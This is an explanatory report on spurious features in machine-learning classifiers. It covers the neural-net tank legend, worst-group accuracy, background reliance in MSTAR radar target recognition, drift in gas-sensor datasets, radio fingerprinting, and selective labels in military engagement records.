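# Spurious features in classifiers trained on sensor and engagement data, and what the choice of learning algorithm changes

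## What a spurious feature is

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a system's training data but does not predict it reliably once the system is in use. This report covers spurious features in classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as labeling a radar return as a tank or a truck. A training procedure derives the classifier's rule from examples. That rule can depend on the ground under the vehicle or the day of the recording, and still appear to distinguish the vehicles themselves until the ground or the day changes. Researchers also discuss the problem under the names shortcut learning and dataset bias.

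### The tank story

The best-known illustration is a story about the US Army. In the usual telling, the Army wanted a neural network (a classifier made of many simple units with adjustable connections) to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. Researchers had 100 pictures of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of the pictures, and it classified all of the other half correctly. When the Pentagon tested it on its own pictures, the network did no better than guessing. The photographers had taken every tank picture on a cloudy day and every picture without tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

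In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern Branwen searched for the source of the tank story and collected versions from 1992 to 2017, which disagree on nearly every detail. In a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, the reverse of the usual version. Other versions contrast American tanks with Russian ones, or real tanks with plywood cutouts. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that the laboratory had developed differently, while a textbook by Blay Whitby blamed the angle of the shadows before and after lunch. The versions place the event anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War, and those that cite a source lead back only to something about as recent as the Dreyfus article. Jeff Kaufman searched separately for *Detecting Tanks* (2015) and found that Hubert Dreyfus called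 the story a "legend" in the 1992 article but dropped that qualification in a book of the same year.

The tank story may be based on real research. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes a two-level statistical classifier for finding targets in aerial photographs. Laveen Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method did well enough on tanks for the Army sponsor to classify the final reports. The doubt about weather seems to have come from an audience member. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin, in an email that a commenter posted in the online discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*, remembered a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a net that detected tanks. He stood up at the end and suggested that the net merely separated a bright picture from a dim one. Branwen suggests that people repeated the question until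 they took it for a finding, while secrecy kept Kanal and Randall from answering it.

That is only a plausible guess. Fredkin did not name the speakers, and Kanal and Randall were not the only people in the field. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), which the CIA released in 2005, covers another trainable recogniser and includes tanks among its test targets. If the talk was Kanal and Randall's, Fredkin may well have been wrong about it, because their system first reduced each photograph to black and white in a way that probably discarded overall brightness. No search can rule out a forgotten failure in a classified file, but nobody has produced evidence of one. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has an entry titled *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, with Branwen's debunking attached.

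Failures of the same kind have been documented. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose account Branwen quotes, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol. The specimens were boxed by class, so the students photographed one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier scored surprisingly well, but a map of the image regions that drove its output showed that it relied on the bubbles and not the insects. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a study by John Zech and colleagues of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network had learned to use a metal token that technicians lay on the patient, in a slightly different place at each hospital. The token indicated which hospital the X-ray came from, and pneumonia was more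 common at some hospitals than at others.

One famous example is a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. The network was real, but its makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

Branwen thinks the tank story exaggerates a real problem. Image networks are now usually trained first on a very large and varied set of photographs, and engineers routinely alter the brightness and colour of training images, so overall brightness is a poor cue. When Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros moved classifiers between photograph collections in 2011, accuracy fell but did not collapse. A car classifier went from 57 to 36 per cent, which is still a loss of more than a third. Branwen's argument is fair for photographs from many cameras and places, but it is much weaker for data collected at one site with one instrument over a few days, as Dietterich's were.

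### Labels, groups and the limits of a test set

Suppose engineers want to train a classifier to tell tanks from trucks, and they collect 1,000 images. For each image they record the correct answer, called its *label*. A *feature* is any property of the input that a classifier could use, such as the outline of the hull, the overall brightness or the texture of the ground. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is on one example, and it is large when the output is confident and wrong. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Before training, the engineers set some images aside as a *held-out test set*, so that they can score the classifier on images that were not used to build it.

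Now suppose that the tanks mostly stood on a gravel lot and the trucks mostly on grass. (Vehicle and ground are also paired in MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of military vehicles.) The vehicle's outline is a *core feature* because it remains correlated with the correct label wherever the classifier is used. The ground is the spurious feature. A *group* is the set of examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature, so this example has four groups. The table compares a rule that uses only the ground with a rule that uses only the outline and gets nine in ten vehicles right on any surface.

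| Group | Images | Ground rule correct | Outline rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks on gravel | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Tanks on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Trucks on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Trucks on gravel | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All images | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

The ground rule is more accurate on average, and it will also be more accurate on the held-out test set, because a random fifth of the collection contains roughly 95 tanks on gravel and 5 on grass, the same proportions as the rest. Engineers who rely on the test set will therefore choose the worse rule. If the classifier is then used where both vehicles are equally common on both surfaces, the ground rule's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, while the outline rule's stays at 90. Such a difference between the training data and the data the classifier is used on is called a *distribution shift*.

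A held-out set does catch *overfitting*, in which a model fits the peculiarities of individual training examples and fails on new ones from the same source. Branwen points out that several people who retell the tank story confuse overfitting with learning a spurious feature. In their versions the network fails on the held-out photographs, which is overfitting, whereas a network that had learned to detect the weather would have done well on them.

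The more revealing number is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. It is zero for the ground rule and 90 per cent for the outline rule. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's posture, set the two standards side by side. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the label, *a* for the spurious feature, *g* = (*y*, *a*) for the group, *f* for the classifier and ℓ for the loss. Then the average loss and the worst-group loss are

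L_avg(f) = Σ_g P(g) · E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g]

L_wg(f) = max_g E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g]

where P(g) is the share of the data that belongs to group *g*, and E[… | g] is the average within that group. In the example, tanks on grass have a share of 0.025. A rule that fails on every one of them pays very little in L_avg and the full price in L_wg. Ordinary training minimises L_avg, in which *a* has no separate role, so nothing in the objective tells gravel apart from a gun barrel.

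The engineers can compute worst-group accuracy on their existing test set if someone recorded what each vehicle stood on and the set contains enough exceptions. Five tanks on grass would give only weak evidence of the accuracy for that group. In the tank story, every tank was photographed under cloud and every empty forest in sun, so two of the four groups are empty, and no analysis of the labels and scores can supply the missing accuracy. Someone has to photograph a tank in the sun or make an image of one.

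*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of synthetic dog pictures that pairs breeds with backgrounds. In one arrangement, 97 per cent of the bulldogs in the first training set sit in a desert and 97 per cent of the labradors on dirt. In a second training set both figures drop to 87 per cent, which gives a training method some evidence that the pairing is unstable. At test time every bulldog sits on dirt and every labrador in a desert. A small standard image network with ordinary training got about 72 per cent right in this arrangement, which the benchmark grades as easy, and 47 per cent in the hardest one. Guessing among the four breeds would get 25 per cent.

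*Reliance* is a property of the classifier and needs its own measurement, which is how much the output changes when only the spurious feature changes. Suppose an image shows a tank on gravel, and we replace the gravel with grass without changing the tank. If the classifier's probability for "tank" drops from 0.95 to 0.15, its reliance on the ground for that image is 0.80. The outline rule's output would not change. Most real classifiers put some weight on the vehicle and some on its surroundings, and heavy reliance on the surroundings does not reduce accuracy as long as the pairing lasts.

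### When context counts as evidence

So far, this report has assumed that the ground is a spurious feature, but researchers do not agree on what makes a feature spurious. In statistics, where the word has an old and fairly clear meaning, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and it comes from coincidence or some third factor. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 machine learning papers, analysed 65 closely, and found that researchers seldom address causes directly. Instead, they call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm.

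A feature can be spurious by one of these standards and not by another. Press coverage quoted by Branwen reported that a skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a growth malignant when a ruler lay beside it, because dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that worry them. The ruler does not cause cancer, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense. The ruler is also not part of the lesion, which makes it irrelevant on most readings. But a doctor looking through a colleague's photographs might well take it as a hint, and it remains predictive in any clinic where dermatologists keep measuring only the lesions that worry them. If patients use the same classifier on photographs of harmless moles with a ruler for scale, it will alarm some of them needlessly.

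The ruler is context, and context is often good evidence. Lynch and colleagues accept this, since people use context too, and they call a feature spurious only if it can trigger a prediction by itself when the object is absent from the picture. That is a useful warning sign, but it misses some cases. For example, a classifier that relies on gravel to detect tanks can misjudge real tanks on grass without ever reporting a tank on an empty gravel lot.

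Of the four reasons, human-likeness suits sensors least. Bell and Wang object that human vision varies between cultures and that engineers often want a system to outperform people. A radar or sonar classifier, for example, may be meant to separate returns that no operator can. Relevance tends to restate the question, because somebody still has to decide what the task is. Generalisation fails as a criterion if a correlation must hold under every possible distribution of data, because one can always describe a distribution in which it breaks, which would make every correlation spurious. Ye and colleagues formally define a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, although it misleads a model precisely because it predicts the label in the training data. Their informal account works better. It says that such features are spurious because their correlation with the label tends to change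 when real-world data shift.

The workable definition for a classifier with a specific job depends on that job, so here a spurious feature is a pattern whose link to the label will not hold in the intended use. The ruler is therefore spurious if patients use the classifier themselves, but legitimate in the clinic. Water around a vessel is fair evidence for telling ships from trucks, but gravel under a tank is not fair evidence of a tank unless tanks will reliably be on gravel where the classifier is used. The definition does not refer to causes, but it requires someone to say before deployment where and on what the classifier will operate, and they may get it wrong.

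*Sensor data* are measurements from instruments such as cameras, radars, sonars and infrared detectors. They reflect the instrument and the circumstances of the recording as well as the object. *Engagement data* are records of military engagements in combat, exercises or simulation, including the tracks of moving objects, shots, outcomes and footage. "Engagement" here does not mean clicks and viewing time, as it does in online services. The label on a sensor image usually identifies what was in front of the instrument, whereas the label in an engagement record may be someone's decision, such as whether to fire, or someone's assessment of the result.

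## How sensor data acquire patterns with no operational meaning

Besides the object itself, a sensor reading reflects the object's surroundings, the particular instrument and the moment of the recording. In symbols, a measurement *x* is

x = m(o, b, s, t)

where *o* is the object, *b* the surroundings, *s* the sensor and *t* the time. The label depends on *o* alone. The classifier receives only *x*, in which all four are mixed, and training will use anything in the mixture that helps to predict the label.

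Whether the background, instrument or day can help a classifier predict the label depends on how people planned the recording. If a crew records every class of object on every background, with every instrument and on every day, always in the same proportions, these conditions carry no information about the label. Few crews can work that way, because towing a vehicle to a second site or flushing one gas out of a chamber before adding another takes time and money. It is easier to finish one class before starting the next, as Dietterich's students did with their boxes of insects. Each class then has its own background or dates, and a test set drawn from the same recordings has the same pairing.

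The resulting patterns are physically real, and a good instrument measures them well. They have no operational meaning because the object does not produce them, as with damp grass around a tank.

### Radar images of vehicles

*Synthetic aperture radar* (SAR) makes images from microwave echoes. An aircraft carries the radar past a scene, and a computer combines the echoes from successive positions as if one long antenna had received them. The resulting image is far sharper than the real antenna could produce from a single position. The radar supplies its own illumination, so it works at night, and microwaves pass through most weather. Each pixel's brightness shows how strong the echo was from one patch of ground. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, without colour or a complete outline. The dark area behind it is its *shadow*, the ground that the vehicle hides from the radar, and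 the rest of the picture is *clutter*. Software that names the vehicle in such an image is called *automatic target recognition* (ATR).

Much ATR research uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection that Sandia National Laboratories recorded in the 1990s for a US military programme. The standard test covers ten vehicles, including two types of tank, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The training set has 2,747 images, recorded with the radar pointing down at 17 degrees, and the test set has 2,425 images recorded at 15 degrees. Neural networks routinely classify more than 95 per cent of the test images correctly, and the best exceed 99 per cent.

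The makers of MSTAR often recorded all the images of one vehicle type against the same background, as Peng, Xie and colleagues explain in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023). *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that all the scenes are flat grassland. The backgrounds therefore look similar, but the vegetation's height, density and water content all change the echo. The test images come from scenes much like the training ones.

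These small differences are enough to identify many of the vehicles. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others, who trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone, with the vehicle and its shadow removed. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing among the ten types. This proves that the clutter contains information about the label, but not that a network trained on whole images uses that information. The vehicle might be so much more informative that the clutter doesn't affect the network's predictions.

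Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested that directly in 2020 in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*. They took an existing network designed for photographs, trained it on whole MSTAR images, and then blacked out parts of the test images. To find the boundaries between vehicle, shadow and clutter, they used SARbake, a set of outlines computed from three-dimensional models of the vehicles. They did not retrain the network between tests, so the scores show what it had already learned to use.

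| Parts of the image left visible | Correct |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter lowered the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. The network misclassified two images in three even though the whole vehicle and its shadow were still visible.

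The averages hide large differences between vehicles. The network recognised the ZSU, an air defence vehicle, 99 per cent of the time from the vehicle alone and 4 per cent from the clutter alone. It recognised the BTR70, a personnel carrier, 6 per cent of the time from the vehicle alone and 70 per cent from the clutter alone. Belloni and colleagues also slid a small black square across the images and recorded the accuracy at each position. For the BTR70 and another light armoured vehicle, the BRDM2, covering part of the vehicle reduced accuracy less than covering part of the background. The ZIL truck scored 97 per cent from clutter alone, but that number may mean very little. The network may output "ZIL" by default whenever its confidence is low, which would be correct for any image of a ZIL.

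A black patch is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the loss in the table may come from the strangeness of the image rather than the missing information. The shadow is already dark, which could explain why hiding it did the least damage. The clutter region may also contain some legitimate evidence, so not every clutter pixel should be counted as spurious. A radar pulse can bounce between the vehicle and the ground before it returns, and these indirect echoes can land outside the vehicle's outline while still depending on its height and shape.

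Masking also leaves an accounting problem. The clutter is worth 23 per cent by itself, but removing it from the full image costs 65 points, so its contribution depends on what else is visible. Li and colleagues dealt with this by using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let *N* be the set of players and v(S) the payoff that a subset *S* of them would earn without the others. The Shapley value of player *i* is

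φ(i) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is what player *i* adds when it joins the subset *S*. The first is a weight, which makes the sum equal to the average amount that *i* adds when the players join one at a time in random order. With the target (T), the shadow (H) and the clutter (C) as the players, the value of the clutter is

φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(TC) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(HC) − v(H)] + ⅓[v(THC) − v(TH)]

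With accuracy as the payoff, the masking results supply every number needed for a worked example except v(∅), the accuracy on a completely black image. A network gives every black image the same answer, which would be right for about one image in ten, so v(∅) can be set to 10 per cent. The clutter's value is then 13/3 + 31/6 + 11/6 + 65/3, or 33 points. The same calculation gives 41.5 points for the vehicle and 13.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to 88 points, the difference in accuracy between the full image and the black one, and the clutter's share is 37.5 per cent. Most of that share comes from the last term, the clutter's contribution when the vehicle and shadow are already visible.

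Li and colleagues used the network's internal score for the correct vehicle, rather than accuracy, as the payoff and replaced the missing regions with faint noise instead of black. They trained eight networks, repeated each experiment five times, and converted the values to shares.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Target | Shadow | Clutter | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 44.5% | 19.6% | 35.9% | 95.7% |
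| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 53.2% | 19.7% | 27.1% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 40.8% | 28.2% | 31.0% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 38.2% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 33.0% | 32.8% | 34.2% | 95.8% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 34.5% | 26.1% | 39.4% | 95.8% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 36.5% | 25.7% | 37.8% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 27.4% | 23.0% | 49.7% | 98.2% |

The clutter accounts for at least a quarter of the score in every network, and in four of the eight it accounts for more than the vehicle does. ConvNeXt-Tiny has the highest test accuracy and the largest clutter share, so an engineer choosing by test accuracy would pick the network that uses the grass most. AM-CNN is only one point less accurate, but its clutter share is little more than half as large.

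Larger networks tend to have larger clutter shares, and Li and colleagues suggest that extra capacity lets a network memorise more of the clutter's texture. But the smallest network has a higher share than four larger ones, and the networks differed in more than size, because only the largest started from weights trained on ordinary photographs. Those starting weights reduced ConvNeXt-Tiny's use of clutter, so the largest share would have been even larger without them. The team also noticed that the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training, affected the clutter's contribution, so they used the same one throughout.

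Li and colleagues then looked for the property of the clutter that identifies the vehicle. One candidate was the *signal-to-clutter ratio*, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean target brightness / mean clutter brightness)

Each vehicle type in MSTAR has its own typical signal-to-clutter ratio, and the ratios in the test set closely follow those in the training set. For the four types with the lowest ratios, the vehicle's contribution to A-ConvNet's score was negative: on balance, the score for the right answer rose when noise replaced the vehicle. To test whether the ratio helped cause the reliance on clutter, the team rescaled the clutter in each image so that the ratio fell at random between 11 and 14 decibels for every vehicle type. Clutter's share of the contribution to the score then fell, so the ratio was part of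 the explanation. Some of clutter's contribution remained, especially in the large networks, because rescaling the brightness leaves the texture of the grass intact.

A Shapley share does not directly measure how much a classifier relies on the background, because it compares the real background with noise, which never surrounds a vehicle in practice. The practical question is how the classifier responds to the same vehicle on different ground. Peng and colleagues tested this by replacing the background of each test image with real clutter that the same sensor had recorded elsewhere during the MSTAR collection. Six ordinarily trained networks, which had scored between 96 and 98 per cent on the original images, lost between 48 and 73 percentage points. The networks with larger clutter shares mostly lost more, so the shares are a reasonable guide to reliance.

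Pasting can leave visible seams, and the SARbake outlines do not always fit the radar image exactly, so some of that loss may come from the editing. In another test, the team largely avoided this problem by keeping the original clutter in place and only making it fainter, which raised the signal-to-clutter ratio by 3 decibels. That should make a vehicle easier to see, but the networks still lost between 24 and 63 points. When the team retrained the networks to ignore the background, the loss from fainter clutter shrank to about 3 points at most, which shows that the vehicle and its shadow contained enough information to classify it.

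The Shapley shares are reported to more decimal places than their precision supports. Peng and colleagues computed them for three of the networks that Li and colleagues had studied. The two teams' clutter shares agree to within two percentage points for AM-CNN and MVGGNet, but for A-ConvNet one team found 24 per cent and the other 36. Their vehicle shares differ by about 7 to 11 points in all three networks. The teams scored the outputs and prepared the images differently, and either difference can change the shares. The two studies are also not independent, because Li Liu is an author of both. A separate group ran the masking experiment on a different network, and its result supports the same conclusion.

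These findings leave MSTAR with a narrower use than its popularity implies. In *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, a symposium paper presented as work in progress, Milligan (2026) argues that high scores on MSTAR show that modern networks are effective but are a poor guide to performance in the field. Besides the problem with the backgrounds, he considers the task artificially easy because every vehicle sits in the centre of a fixed-size image, with nothing else in the scene and little variety of clutter. In his preliminary experiments on another collection, ATRNet-STAR, modest shifts and rotations of the target substantially reduced accuracy. The people who prepared the MSTAR data also introduced the pattern of central placement. It makes a classifier fragile, but it doesn't give a false clue to a vehicle's identity because it is the same for every vehicle.

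### Gas sensors in a wind tunnel

Grass differs from field to field, so a background can reveal a location. Sensor readings that change over time can similarly reveal when they were recorded. Metal-oxide gas sensors are cheap devices whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with their surface. Each sensor responds to many gases, so engineers combine several kinds and train a classifier to recognise the pattern of responses. The sensors also *drift*: their response to the same gas under the same conditions changes gradually and unpredictably. This happens because the surface ages, traces of earlier gases stick to it, and temperature and humidity vary.

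In 2013 Alexander Vergara and colleagues published 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months with 72 metal-oxide sensors in a wind tunnel. In each 260-second recording, the sensors are in clean air for the first 20 seconds, and then gas enters the tunnel until the 200th second. A fan cleared the tunnel for several minutes between recordings. Other researchers adopted the collection as a standard test for gas classifiers.

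Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, found a flaw in the dataset from its file names, which contain the time of each recording. The original team had recorded the gases in blocks, often several weeks apart, and never alternated gases from one trial to the next. Their article said they repeated the procedure for all the settings "in a random order", which a reader could easily take to include the choice of gas.

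Because the sensors drifted and each gas was recorded on its own dates, a sensor's resistance in clean air could reveal which gas was about to enter the tunnel. To test this, Dennler and colleagues divided the recordings into windows of a tenth of a second and trained a separate classifier on each window. They used a linear support vector machine, a simple method that separates classes with flat boundaries. They trained it on a random 80 per cent of the trials and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. In the first window, 20 seconds before any gas was released, accuracy was 94.3 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing among the ten gases. After 40 seconds, when the gas had reached the sensors, accuracy was 100 per cent, so a researcher who looked only at the later readings would have thought the classifier detected gases perfectly.

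Engineers usually correct for drift by subtracting the first reading of each trial from all the later ones. Every trial then starts at zero, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance in the first window. By the fifth second it was clearly above chance again, although the gas was still 15 seconds away. The correction had removed the baseline's starting level but not the slight drift within each trial, and the shape of that drift had also changed over the months.

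To find out how well the sensors could really tell gases apart, the team selected the data with the least drift. They kept only methanol, ethylene and butanol, which the original team had recorded close together in time, dropped the sensor type that drifted most, and switched to a steadier sensor board. With the raw readings, accuracy was about 75 per cent before the gas arrived and hardly changed afterwards, so the gas contributed almost nothing to the result. With the first reading subtracted, accuracy stayed just above the chance level of 33 per cent until the gas was released, then slowly climbed to a little over 60 per cent.

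That last result is what a sound experiment should produce, and it is much worse than the near-perfect scores on the full collection, even though three gases should be easier to separate than ten. The comparison probably understates the sensors' performance a little, because the steadier board stood to one side of the gas plume and probably received less gas. Lower exposure may also be why it was steadier. Drift was strongest on the boards in the middle of the plume, which suggests that exposure to gas causes some of it. If so, residue from earlier trials in a block of methanol recordings may help a classifier identify the next trial as methanol.

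Dennler and colleagues identified 17 publications whose classification results the flaw may have inflated, but they do not dismiss the dataset altogether. Other researchers have used it to estimate the distance to a gas source from how the concentration fluctuates in turbulent air, and those results do not depend on which gas is in the tunnel. This alone does not show that the distance results are sound, because the original team also varied the distance in sequence. Later work provides better evidence by confirming the results on newly recorded data.

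To remedy this, they mainly recommend changing the order and timing of measurements. Experimenters should present the gases in random order and measure a reference gas at short intervals, so that drift shows up as a change in the reference reading. If changing gases for every trial is impractical, experimenters should return to each gas in several separate blocks and keep the training and test blocks apart in time.

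Separating the blocks can greatly change the scores. In *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025) used a different collection, in which 16 metal-oxide sensors recorded six gases over 36 months. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Six methods scored between 0.95 and 0.99 when they randomly split recordings from the whole period between training and test. The scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.76 when they trained the same methods on the first five of ten chronological batches and tested them on the last five.

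Not all of that fall is due to spurious features. The early batches contain only 3,633 of the 13,910 recordings, so the classifiers had far less to learn from. The sensors' response to the gases had also changed, which would hurt even a classifier that used only the true response to a gas. Drift helped the classifier in the wind-tunnel data by revealing the label, but it mainly hurt classifiers in the chronological test. A random split hides both effects because the classifier trains on examples from every period it is tested on.

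### Radio fingerprints

The same problem is harder to see in radio signals, which have no visible background. *Radio fingerprinting* identifies a transmitter by flaws in its hardware. Two devices of the same model differ slightly in their oscillators, mixers and amplifiers, and these differences distort every signal they send. Engineers want to use the distortions to admit known devices to a network, since an attacker can easily copy a software address. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a military use, gathering intelligence about an adversary's equipment.

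The distortion reaches the classifier only after two others have been added to it. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*, write the signal that receiver *j* records from transmitter *i* as

x = g_j( h_ij( f_i(s) ) )

Here *s* is the signal the transmitter was supposed to send, and f_i is the effect of its hardware flaws. The function h_ij is the *channel*, which covers everything that happens to the signal on the way to the receiver, including reflections from walls and furniture. The effect of the receiver's flaws is g_j. Only f_i belongs to the device the classifier should recognise.

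Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, show that the three effects become a simple sum if one splits the signal into its frequencies over time and takes logarithms. For a strong signal,

log|X| ≈ log|G| + log|H| + log|F|

where *G*, *H* and *F* are the contributions of the receiver, the channel and the transmitter. Suppose each transmitter stays on its own shelf while an engineer records the training data. Then *H* differs from one device to the next and remains constant for each, exactly as *F* does. Nothing in the data separates the device from the shelf, and the reflections in a room may well be easier to detect than the flaws in an amplifier.

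If one receiver records every transmitter, *G* is the same in all the examples and does not distinguish the devices. But the classifier has learned how each device's signal looks through that receiver. He and colleagues describe the result as a coupled fingerprint, which identifies the transmitter, the channel and the receiver as a single system. Replacing the receiver changes all the signals, and some of them then resemble those of a different device. The coupled fingerprint predicts the label only while the old receiver is in use, so it is spurious for any system that has to keep working after the receiver is replaced.

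Pan and colleagues measured how well classifiers trained in the ordinary way identify transmitters when the signals come from new receivers. They used signals from six transmitters in WiSig, a public collection of real WiFi signals recorded at an indoor test site. The devices stayed in place, and software corrected for the channel as far as it could. They trained on signals from two to five receivers on the first day, then tested on other receivers on the same day and on three later days in the same month. Random guessing among the six transmitters would be correct about 17 per cent of the time.

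| Receivers used in training | New receivers, same day | New receivers, later days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 60.1–62.2% |
| 3 | 68.1% | 71.0–72.5% |
| 4 | 70.4% | 63.4–65.6% |
| 5 | 77.2% | 70.0–71.8% |

When the day changed, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points for the classifiers trained on four or five receivers but rose slightly for the other two. These mixed results are plausible for a quiet indoor site where nothing moved, but it isn't safe to expect the same outdoors. Training on more receivers helped on the first day, though each extra receiver also added training examples, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the variety of receivers.

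The table contains only new receivers, so it does not show how much accuracy falls when the receiver changes. He and colleagues measured this drop in a simulation, with twelve transmitters and three receivers whose flaws they chose. A network trained on raw signal samples correctly identified 95 per cent of the signals on its original receiver, 55 per cent on a second and 43 per cent on a third. With three other ways of preparing the signal, accuracy fell by between 26 and 40 percentage points. The size of these losses depends on the chosen flaws, and real receivers could differ from one another more or less than the simulated ones did.

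Tests on real equipment show that the loss varies with the receiver. Ma and colleagues tested several methods on ten LoRa devices (low-power, long-range radios) and twenty receivers of six types. Networks that used raw samples did well on some of the new receivers, but did much worse than other methods on three USRP N210 receivers, which the training data had not included. An engineer who tested on a receiver similar to the one used in training could therefore conclude that the problem did not exist.

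A change of surroundings can be even worse. He and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Amani Al-Shawabka and others in which accuracy fell from 85 to 9 per cent when the training and test signals came from different environments. In their own simulation, they kept the receiver and changed the pattern of echoes in the channel. The network that used raw samples lost more than 45 points of accuracy, while one that used the signal's frequencies lost only 5 to 8, so the way engineers prepare the signal can matter as much as the change itself. Ma and colleagues warn that removing the channel's effect altogether can also erase some of the hardware flaws. These flaws occupy the same samples as the echoes from the walls, so an analyst can't outline them as they could a tank in a radar image.

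## How records of military engagements mislead a classifier

The teams that made the radar images of tanks and the gas recordings knew the correct label for each example because they had parked the tank or released the gas themselves. The label in a combat record may depend on whether anyone fired, whether a camera saw the result and who wrote the report.

An engagement record usually describes the situation beforehand, what each side did and how it ended. In *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021) used a Brazilian Air Force simulator to produce 3,729 air battles of 12 minutes each, containing 10,316 engagements. For each engagement, they kept the state of the aircraft just before it began. The label was a score, averaged over the engagement, that combined the distances between aircraft, their position relative to the patrol point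 and the number of missiles used. A model trained on these states and scores estimates how well a new engagement will go.

### Outcomes only for targets that someone engaged

Suppose an air-defence unit wants a classifier that separates hostile aircraft from civil ones, and that 200 hostile aircraft and 900 civil flights cross its region. Half of the hostile aircraft fly low, and the crews engage only those. They confirm each one from the wreckage and enter it in the log. The civil flights enter the log when they land. Nobody confirms what the other 100 hostile aircraft were, so the log omits them.

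| Aircraft | In the sky | In the log | Rule "low means hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, low | 100 | 100 | Right |
| Hostile, high | 100 | 0 | Wrong |
| Civil, low | 45 | 45 | Wrong |
| Civil, high | 855 | 855 | Right |

The rule "low means hostile" is right about 955 of the 1,000 aircraft in the log, or 95.5 per cent. It finds every hostile aircraft in the log but only half of all the hostile aircraft in the sky. A held-out test set would not expose the problem, because it would come from the same log. If another rule, based on how aircraft respond to radio calls, were right about 90 per cent of aircraft of every kind, it would be less accurate than the altitude rule on the log. It would be more accurate over all 1,100 aircraft, where the altitude rule is right about only 87 per cent.

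Altitude carries some information, since low aircraft are more likely to be hostile than high ones, but the difference is larger in the log than in the sky. None of the high aircraft in the log is hostile, while more than one in ten of those in the sky is. This discrepancy comes entirely from the crews' choice of targets. If the classifier then guides the crews, they will keep engaging low aircraft, and next year's log will have the same bias.

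Careless record-keeping can make the rule look even better. If someone enters the 100 unconfirmed aircraft as "not hostile", the rule's score rises to 95.9 per cent, because every hostile aircraft the rule misses then counts as a correct answer.

Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can learn whether that person would have returned to court. A similar problem in medicine, long known as verification bias, arises when doctors order the definitive test only for some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work by Corbin and others showing that testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can give a badly wrong estimate of how it will perform on everyone else.

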